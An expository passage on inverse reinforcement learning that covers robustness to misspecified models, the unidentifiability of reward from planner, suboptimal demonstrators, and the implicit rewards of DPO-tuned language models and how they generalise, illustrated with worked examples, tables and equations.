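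*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines when an assumed model of behaviour is robust to misspecification. The analyst assumes one model of how rewards produce policies, while the agent follows another. The assumed model is robust if the reward the analyst infers is always equivalent to the true one. The stricter form of equivalence requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order by expected return, excluding the regularisation penalty, while the looser form requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

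Under the stricter notion, Skalse and Abate prove that the entropy-regularised model is robust to a wrong $\tau$ and to no other misspecification. The proof uses the fact that only potential shaping, positive scaling, and changes to next-state rewards that average to zero preserve the ranking. The first and last do not affect the model's predictions, and scaling the reward has the same effect as changing $\tau$. Any other difference between the assumed and actual models therefore produces a wrong ranking for some reward.

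Assuming a penalty of the wrong shape can change which of two policies the inferred reward favours. Suppose an agent with a single state and three actions chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If rewards are scaled so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1, the middle action gets 0.61 under Shannon entropy and 0.71 under Tsallis-1/2. A policy that takes the best action two thirds of the time and the worst one third of the time scores 0.67, so it is better than always taking the middle action under Shannon entropy but worse under Tsallis-1/2. Both penalties rank the three actions in the same order, which is enough for some applications.

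The looser notion of equivalence helps the Boltzmann-rational model more. That model still identifies the correct optimal policies if the agent gives every action positive probability and its most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The entropy-regularised model has no equally simple guarantee, since its agents sometimes favour a suboptimal action, as with room A. Skalse and Abate prove that the model with no penalty tolerates no misspecification under either notion, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

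### The discount factor and the transition law

A wrong discount factor changes the shaping subspace $U$ itself. Suppose the true discount factor is $\gamma$, the analyst assumes $\hat\gamma$, and the inferred reward has value function $\hat V$ under that assumption. Then

$$\hat r=\nabla\bar h(\mu)+(E-\hat\gamma P)\hat V=\nabla\bar h(\mu)+(E-\gamma P)\hat V-(\hat\gamma-\gamma)P\hat V.$$

The first two terms on the right form a reward that explains the behaviour. The last term is the error, which equals the mistake in the discount factor times the expected value of the next state.

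The error from assuming the wrong discount factor depends on which reward the analyst picks. The reward $\log\pi$ has $\hat V=0$, so it explains the behaviour under every discount factor. A state-based reward is much more sensitive. In the example, the inferred gap between the states is $\log3/\hat\gamma$, which is 1.22 if the analyst assumes 0.9 and 10.99 if the analyst assumes 0.1. The true gap is 2.20, with a discount factor of 0.5.

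Even a tiny error in the discount factor can be serious if $\hat V$ is large. Suppose $\hat\gamma=0.51$ and the reward is $\log\pi$ plus the shaping term with potential 1,000 in state 2 and zero in state 1. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly under the analyst's model. Under the true discount factor, however, it contains a penalty of 10 for each step toward state 2, and an agent with this reward would take such a step about once in 7,000 times. With a potential of −1,000 in state 2, the agent would almost never step toward state 1.

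This is why Skalse and Abate's theorem on the discount factor is so negative. They measure the distance between rewards with a STARC metric, which runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 1 for opposite rewards. If a model is invariant to potential shaping and the agent's actions affect the next state somewhere, any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. The theorem covers all possible rewards, including those in which an enormous shaping term hides a small preference. If the value function varies by no more than a few units, as for the state-based reward, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor does little harm.

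They prove a similar theorem for a wrong transition law, using rewards that depend on the next state. In the earlier example of a building where a coin flip sends the agent to room A or room B, a reward of $M$ in A and $-M$ in B doesn't affect the agent's choice. But an analyst who thinks that A has probability 0.51 believes that this reward adds $0.02M$ to the expected reward for entering the building, and choosing $M$ can make that any amount. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, a wrong transition law is harmless if it has the same shaping subspace as the true one, because the gradient of the penalty doesn't depend on the dynamics.

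### Small errors in the policy

Skalse and Abate's results with distances build on *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). One of them shows that, for any continuous model, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the inferred reward almost as far from the true reward as the metric allows. This seems to contradict the error bounds from the section on estimation.

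The example behind it has one state, two actions and Shannon entropy at $\tau=1$. A reward gap of 0.01 gives the first action a probability of 0.5025. If the analyst estimates this probability as 0.4975, the inferred gap is −0.01, which is the opposite reward. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, because the metric rescales both to the same size before comparing them. This is consistent with the earlier bounds, which measure error in units of reward. In those units the mistake is only 0.02, and an agent that acted on the inferred reward would lose about 0.00005 in regularised return. Skalse and Abate note that their proof shows the problem only for rewards very close to zero, and that it would be natural to exclude these.

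### Separating reward from rationality

The mistakes so far concern details of the agent's behaviour, and we have still assumed that it roughly pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop even that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which can be any function from rewards to policies. Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. The table adapts their examples to the two-state agent.

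| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| $2\log3$ for each step from state 2 | Maximises discounted reward minus penalty |
| Zero | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward |
| $\log\pi$ | Maximises immediate reward minus penalty |
| $-2\log3$ for each step from state 2 | Minimises discounted reward plus penalty |

Observing more environments can't distinguish the agent in the first row from the agent in the last, since the two behave identically in every environment. The rank condition for two experts doesn't help either, because it assumes the planner is known.

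The usual remedy for such ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation, but most of the paper argues that this fails too. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any such program needs little extra code to output the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The second and third rows of the table need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The last row needs a program hardly longer than the first row's, because it only adds two minus signs.

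Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation a person would endorse is not close to the minimum, because it has to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine, and which of these effects count as mistakes. This step is a conjecture, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. Human preferences and planning are surely complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces the behaviour might well work by representing the preferences and planning. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, since one could write the whole of history into either, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

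But this reply doesn't solve the problem of inferring rewards. Even if the intended explanation were the simplest, its negation would be almost as simple, and a difference of a few characters of code is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants. A physicist who only needs predictions can ignore such a choice, but it matters when a machine is going to maximise the inferred reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from observation alone. The regularised model is a strong assumption of this kind because it fixes the planner completely. Weaker assumptions may be enough. One approach they discuss starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour, and another trains a model of the planner on tasks where the reward is known. Skalse and Abate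 report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

In a milder case, the demonstrator has the assumed penalty but optimises imperfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cover this case in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They require that, for every reward in the analyst's family, the demonstrator's regularised return be within $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ of that of an agent optimal for the true reward. With $K$ demonstrators, their algorithm's guarantee then weakens from $\hat\varepsilon$ to $\hat\varepsilon+2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. More demonstrations reduce $\hat\varepsilon$ but not $2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$.

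Suppose the agent in the example should head for state 2 with probability 0.75 but does so with probability 0.70. For rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 2, $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is about 0.146, so the guarantee worsens by 0.29. The actual error is far smaller. If an analyst exactly fits the observed probability of 0.70, the ideal agent is only 0.006 suboptimal under the recovered reward. The transfer bounds worsen more because they multiply the extra term by the same huge constants as before.

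The analyst also can't estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ from the demonstrations, because the imperfect agent is exactly optimal for a slightly different reward.

Kim and colleagues make this outside knowledge explicit. Their agents have no penalty, and their rewards are non-negative and sum to one. For each demonstrator $k$, the analyst declares an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on its suboptimality, then keeps every reward that respects all the limits. A reward $r$ passes if there is a function $v$ of the state with

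$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0\cdot v-r\cdot\mu_k\ \le\ \varepsilon_k$$

for every state-action pair and every demonstrator. These conditions are linear, so ordinary linear programming can handle them.

If no error is allowed, the only rewards that explain the two-state agent are those that explain any agent. Allowing the agent to earn slightly less than the best policy also admits informative rewards. Under a reward of $\tfrac12$ for each step from state 2, the agent earns $\tfrac{5}{16}$ and the best policy earns $\tfrac{6}{16}$. Under the opposite reward, $\tfrac12$ for each step from state 1, the agent earns $\tfrac{3}{16}$ and the best policy again earns $\tfrac{6}{16}$. If the limit on this shortfall is at least $\tfrac1{16}$ but less than $\tfrac3{16}$, it admits the first reward and excludes the second. A lower limit excludes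 both, and a higher one admits both.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a fraction $\alpha$ of its time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and the new demonstrator's limit is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if the others have visited ten pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its time elsewhere, the condition requires a limit below 0.02. Kim and colleagues call this condition sufficient and give the exact one in an appendix.

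They also bound how suboptimal the ideal behaviour can be under any reward that remains. One bound is small when some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to the ideal one and the average of their limits, with the same weights, is small. If the ideal policy is deterministic, its occupancy measure is a corner of $\mathcal M$, and an average can only be close to a corner if at least one demonstrator is. The other bound doesn't need a good demonstrator, but for every badly wrong reward it needs a demonstrator whose limit rules that reward out and is nearly exact under a suitable correct reward. So poor demonstrators can be informative, but only if the analyst knows quite precisely how suboptimal they are.

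The paper compares this method with a maximum-entropy estimator and one based on rankings of the demonstrators. For each of these two estimators, it constructs data on which the first bound is arbitrarily small but the ideal behaviour remains suboptimal by a fixed amount under the estimated reward. These worst cases don't show how often the estimators fail in practice.

Prior beliefs about the reward are another source of outside knowledge. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a guess at the demonstrator's costs. They look for costs close to that guess, together with a policy that is optimal under those costs and does at least as well as the demonstrator. Their regulariser acts on the costs, not on the policy as $h$ does.

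When the agent is optimal in the regularised model, a class of rewards explains its behaviour, and picking the one closest to the prior guess is one more convention for choosing among them. This is equivalent to starting the earlier gradient method from that guess. The guess has more influence when the demonstrator is imperfect, because the analyst may also dismiss some of the behaviour as error.

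### Data that can test the penalty

The most direct test is to add a known reward and observe how the agent responds. Suppose the analyst pays the two-state agent an amount $z$ for each step that begins in state 1, and the agent values the payment at exactly $z$. The table gives the probability of heading for state 2 under four penalties, each of which can explain the original behaviour with a state-based reward.

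| Payment | Shannon, τ = 1 | Shannon, τ = 2 | Tsallis-1/2, τ = 1 | Tsallis-1/2, τ = 1.216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 19.8% | 3.7% | 5.4% |

A payment of 1 reveals $\tau$ if the analyst already knows the shape of the penalty, but it doesn't reveal the shape, because the first and last columns agree at that payment. Large payments separate those two columns, because the penalties differ most for rare actions.

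The payment at which the agent becomes indifferent between the states is especially useful because it equals the reward gap if the penalty treats the two actions alike, whatever the penalty's shape or strength. This payment is 2.20, 4.39, 1.69 and 2.06 for the four columns.

Convex duality shows how much such experiments can reveal. With one state and two actions, an agent with reward gap $y$ and an additional payment $z$ for the first action maximises

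$$(y+z)\,x-f(x)=zx-\big(f(x)-yx\big).$$

The agent's responses to all possible payments give the derivative of the conjugate of $f(x)-yx$. Integrating and conjugating again recovers that function, up to a constant. But the experiments can't determine which part of it comes from $f$ and which from $yx$. An agent that likes the first action responds to every payment in the same way as one that has no preference but incurs a penalty for avoiding that action. We can separate $f$ from $y$ by assuming that the penalty is symmetric across actions, but this is again an assumption about the agent.

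Observing the agent in a second environment gives a weaker test that needs no known rewards. The same reward must explain both behaviours, so the gradients of the penalty at the two policies may differ only by a sum of shaping terms from the two environments. When the rank condition for two experts holds, the behaviours must satisfy $|S||A|-2|S|+1$ equations, which is 73 for a grid of 36 cells with four actions.

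The original and swapped two-state worlds put only one condition on behaviours that share a reward. The regulariser's gradient for "stay" minus its gradient for "move", summed over the two states, must be the same in both worlds. Suppose an agent stays with probability 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and after the swap with probability $\tfrac23$ in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. Under Shannon entropy both sums are $-\log2$, so some reward explains both behaviours. One such reward is 0 for staying and 0.27 for moving in state 1, and 1.70 for staying and 2.12 for moving in state 2. Under Tsallis-1/2 entropy the sums are −0.555 and −0.611, so no reward explains both.

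With real data, the analyst would need about 20,000 visits to each state in each world before this difference reached twice its standard error. The test can't detect a wrong $\tau$, because that multiplies both totals by the same factor. In this pair of worlds it can't detect a wrong discount factor either, because the equation is the same for every $\gamma$. The original agent, with its symmetric 3-to-1 odds, would pass the test under both penalties.

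## Reading a reward from a fine-tuned language model

The developers of a fine-tuned language model choose the penalty, whereas an analyst studying a person has to guess it. They usually start from a model that already writes fluently, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train it to maximise a reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference. This KL term is the relative-entropy penalty, so anyone who has both models and knows $\tau$ should be able to compute the reward from the two models' probabilities.

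### Whole responses to a single prompt

Treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as one action, after which the episode ends. No future remains to shape, so two rewards are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant for each prompt. The gradient of relative entropy then gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),\qquad c(x)=\tau\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

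The constant $c(x)$ is the best regularised return for the prompt. Computing it requires summing over every possible response, which is infeasible in practice. Without it, the log-ratios only allow comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a use for this formula that avoids the constant. In the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises the language model for that reward. The reward model typically assumes the Bradley–Terry rule, under which people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Only the difference matters, so $c(x)$ cancels. Direct Preference Optimization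 (DPO) therefore substitutes the log-ratios for the reward and trains the language model itself on the comparisons, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

over pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\tau$.) The log-ratio times $\tau$ is the model's *implicit reward*.

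DPO learns from comparisons rather than demonstrations, so it isn't inverse reinforcement learning in the usual sense. It uses the pairing of reward classes with policies as a change of variables, and searches over policies where RLHF searches over rewards. The change of variables loses nothing because comparisons, like policies, determine the reward only up to a constant per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response positive probability, each reward class contains exactly one reward of the form $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is the member with $c(x)=0$, as in the zero-value convention.

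Suppose people prefer response A to response B two times in three, and the reference policy picks A with probability 0.6. The reward gap is then $\log 2$. With $\tau=1$, the optimal policy doubles the odds of A and picks it with probability 0.75. With $\tau=0.1$, the paper's default, it multiplies the odds by $2^{10}$ and picks A with probability 0.9993. The implicit reward gap is $\log 2$ for both policies.

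### Rewards for individual tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so we can also treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO in this setting. Each action appends its token with certainty, there is no discounting, and the value is zero once the response has ended. The earlier contraction argument needed $\gamma<1$, but if responses have a maximum length, we can solve the Bellman equation backwards from their ends. For each token $a$ that turns the text $s$ into $s'$, the solution satisfies

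$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

Adding this up along a response cancels every value except the one at the start:

$$\sum_t\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0).$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the left side is the log-ratio of the whole response, and $V(s_0)$ is the constant $c(x)$.

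Suppose, for example, that every response has two tokens, the reference model chooses uniformly at random at each step, and $\tau=1$. The model receives its whole reward at the end of the response.

| Response | Reward | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | log 6 ≈ 1.792 | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| very bad | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.288 | −0.693 | −0.405 |
| quite good | 0 | −0.405 | −0.693 | −1.099 |
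| quite bad | log 3 ≈ 1.099 | −0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |

Each sum is the reward minus the prompt's value, $\log3\approx1.099$. Although "Very" has no reward of its own, its log-ratio is positive because it leads to endings with higher rewards.

The policy therefore determines the total reward of each response, up to the constant, but not how that total divides among the tokens. Any two token rewards with the same totals differ by a shaping term, whose potential is zero at the prompt and, after each token, equals minus the sum of the differences between the two rewards so far. This potential is well defined because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response, and it returns to zero at the end of every response because the totals are equal. A very low log-ratio on a token means that the response's prospects fell there, which may not be where an annotator saw the mistake.

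As the earlier sections showed, adding a constant reward per step doesn't change the optimal behaviour of an agent that never stops. But a language model's responses end, so adding a positive constant reward per token favours longer responses.

Rafailov and colleagues examined whether the token log-ratios identify errors in practice. They took a summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios of a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters identified the altered words and stayed similar elsewhere. They call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

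The sign of an implicit reward is also a poor guide to a response's quality. The reward's average over the reference model's responses equals $-\tau$ times the KL divergence from the tuned model to the reference, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. In the table the average is −0.203. The same paper uses this negative average to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely, since developers commonly train the reference model on those responses.

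### Why other divergences need steepness

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace the KL penalty by $\tau\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(u)$, where $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and $f$ is convex. They prove that

$$r(x,y)=\tau f'\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

if the reference gives every response positive probability, $f'$ is invertible, and zero lies outside the domain of $f'$. For a differentiable convex function on the positive numbers, the last two conditions are strict convexity and steepness.

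| Divergence | $f'(u)$ | Limit as $u\to0$ | Formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (the usual one) | $\log u+1$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| α-divergence, $0<\alpha<1$ | $(1-u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Chi-squared, $\tfrac12(u-1)^2$ | $u-1$ | $-1$ | No |
| Total variation | $\pm\tfrac12$ | $-\tfrac12$ | No |

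If the regulariser isn't steep, the optimal policy may give some responses probability zero. As with any unused action, the true reward of such a response can be any amount lower than the formula gives. This amount differs between responses, so unlike the constant, it doesn't cancel when two responses are compared.

If the reference gives two responses equal probability, the penalty is chi-squared with $\tau=1$, and the reward gap is 5, then the optimal policy always picks the better response. So $u$ is 2 for the better response and 0 for the other, and the formula returns a gap of 2. Under the true gap, people would prefer the better response 99.3% of the time, but a DPO loss built on this formula can't represent a preference above 88% for this pair, whatever the policy.

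Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, nevertheless add the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, because the KL penalty alone lets the policy move too far towards responses that the preference data barely cover, where the learned reward may be wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\tau=0.1$, a KL-regularised optimum can make a response up to about $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times likelier than the reference does. The combined penalty reduces this to about 11, up to a constant factor. In their method, χPO, the log-ratio $\log u$ in DPO becomes $u+\log u$. The KL part makes the combined penalty steep. In the example, the optimal policy now picks the worse response 4.1% of the time, and the formula returns the correct gap of 5.

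They note that any positive weight on the KL part is enough for their guarantees. But the weight matters a great deal when reading a reward from the finished policy. With a weight of 0.01, the worse response in the example has a probability of about $10^{-130}$. The formula still holds, but using it requires computing that probability accurately.

### The exact optimum and the trained model

The duality guarantees these formulas only for an exact optimum, and training rarely ends at one. Suppose the developers in the first example use the true reward gap of 0.693 with $\tau=0.1$, but stop training when the model picks A 90% of the time instead of 99.93%. The log-ratios then imply a gap of only $0.1\cdot\log6\approx0.179$. As with any imperfect agent, an observer can't detect this error from the model's probabilities.

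When each pair of responses has a single label, the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the implicit gap grows, for any $\tau$, so the best fit is an infinite gap even if the true preference is weak. The gap after training then depends on when training stops and on what the model has learned from other pairs.

The experiments in the DPO paper also show that methods with the same optimum can produce different results. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Both methods are designed to maximise the same regularised objective, but DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward and DPO had only comparisons. So at least the PPO runs ended well short of the optimum.

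The choice of divergence makes a similar difference. On a dialogue dataset, Wang and colleagues report an alignment accuracy (presumably the share of preference pairs that the model orders correctly) of 67.2% for reverse KL, 66.8% for Jensen–Shannon and 54.3% for forward KL. All three penalties are steep and can represent every reward class, so the duality does not explain the differences in accuracy. Forward KL produced the most varied text.

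Searching harder for high-reward text can expose errors in the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that, for a fixed prompt, searching for the most likely continuation under a DPO model is the same as searching for the highest reward under the KL-regularised objective. In their summarisation test, keeping five candidate continuations at each step instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, which they take as a sign of over-optimisation.

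### How well implicit rewards generalise

A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses. For the rest, the implicit reward depends on how the network generalises, which convex duality does not describe.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which apply a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same data and loss, so only the formula for the reward differed. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three random seeds and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

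| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The implicit models did better on maths and code after training on chat, so they aren't worse in general. The largest difference, 98.8% against 51.5%, comes from one test set.

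A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. The researchers trained four models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, using four fixed wordings of each. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so training had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

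Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes token probabilities. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probabilities of others that could appear in the same place, including its synonyms. Training on a response that agrees can therefore make other ways of agreeing less likely, and training against a response that disagrees can make other ways of disagreeing more likely. In a simplified case with one-token responses and a frozen internal representation, they prove that an implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training, whereas an explicit reward can generalise.

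The model that fails on paraphrases is, like any fully mixed policy, the exact optimum for some reward. That reward favours four particular sentences and penalises other ways of agreeing, which is not what the model was meant to learn from the preference data.

The paper also tests a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%, although the language models behind the implicit rewards never produced a correct cycle. This is possible because an implicit reward depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and both can be tiny. With $\tau=0.1$, a reward margin of 1 is possible even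 if the chance of a correct response rises only from one in a trillion to about one in 45 million.

A model that ranks unfamiliar responses poorly doesn't necessarily write poorly. In the original DPO experiments, models trained to summarise Reddit posts also summarised news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, and the PPO model's 26% of the time.

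Explicit rewards also did better in a more recent but less controlled comparison. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of a DPO model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, which averages 55.4 on one measure and 31.1 on another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model from the same family of base models, scores 68.0 and 46.6. Different developers trained the two models for different purposes, so some of the gap may come from the training data rather than from how each model computes its reward.
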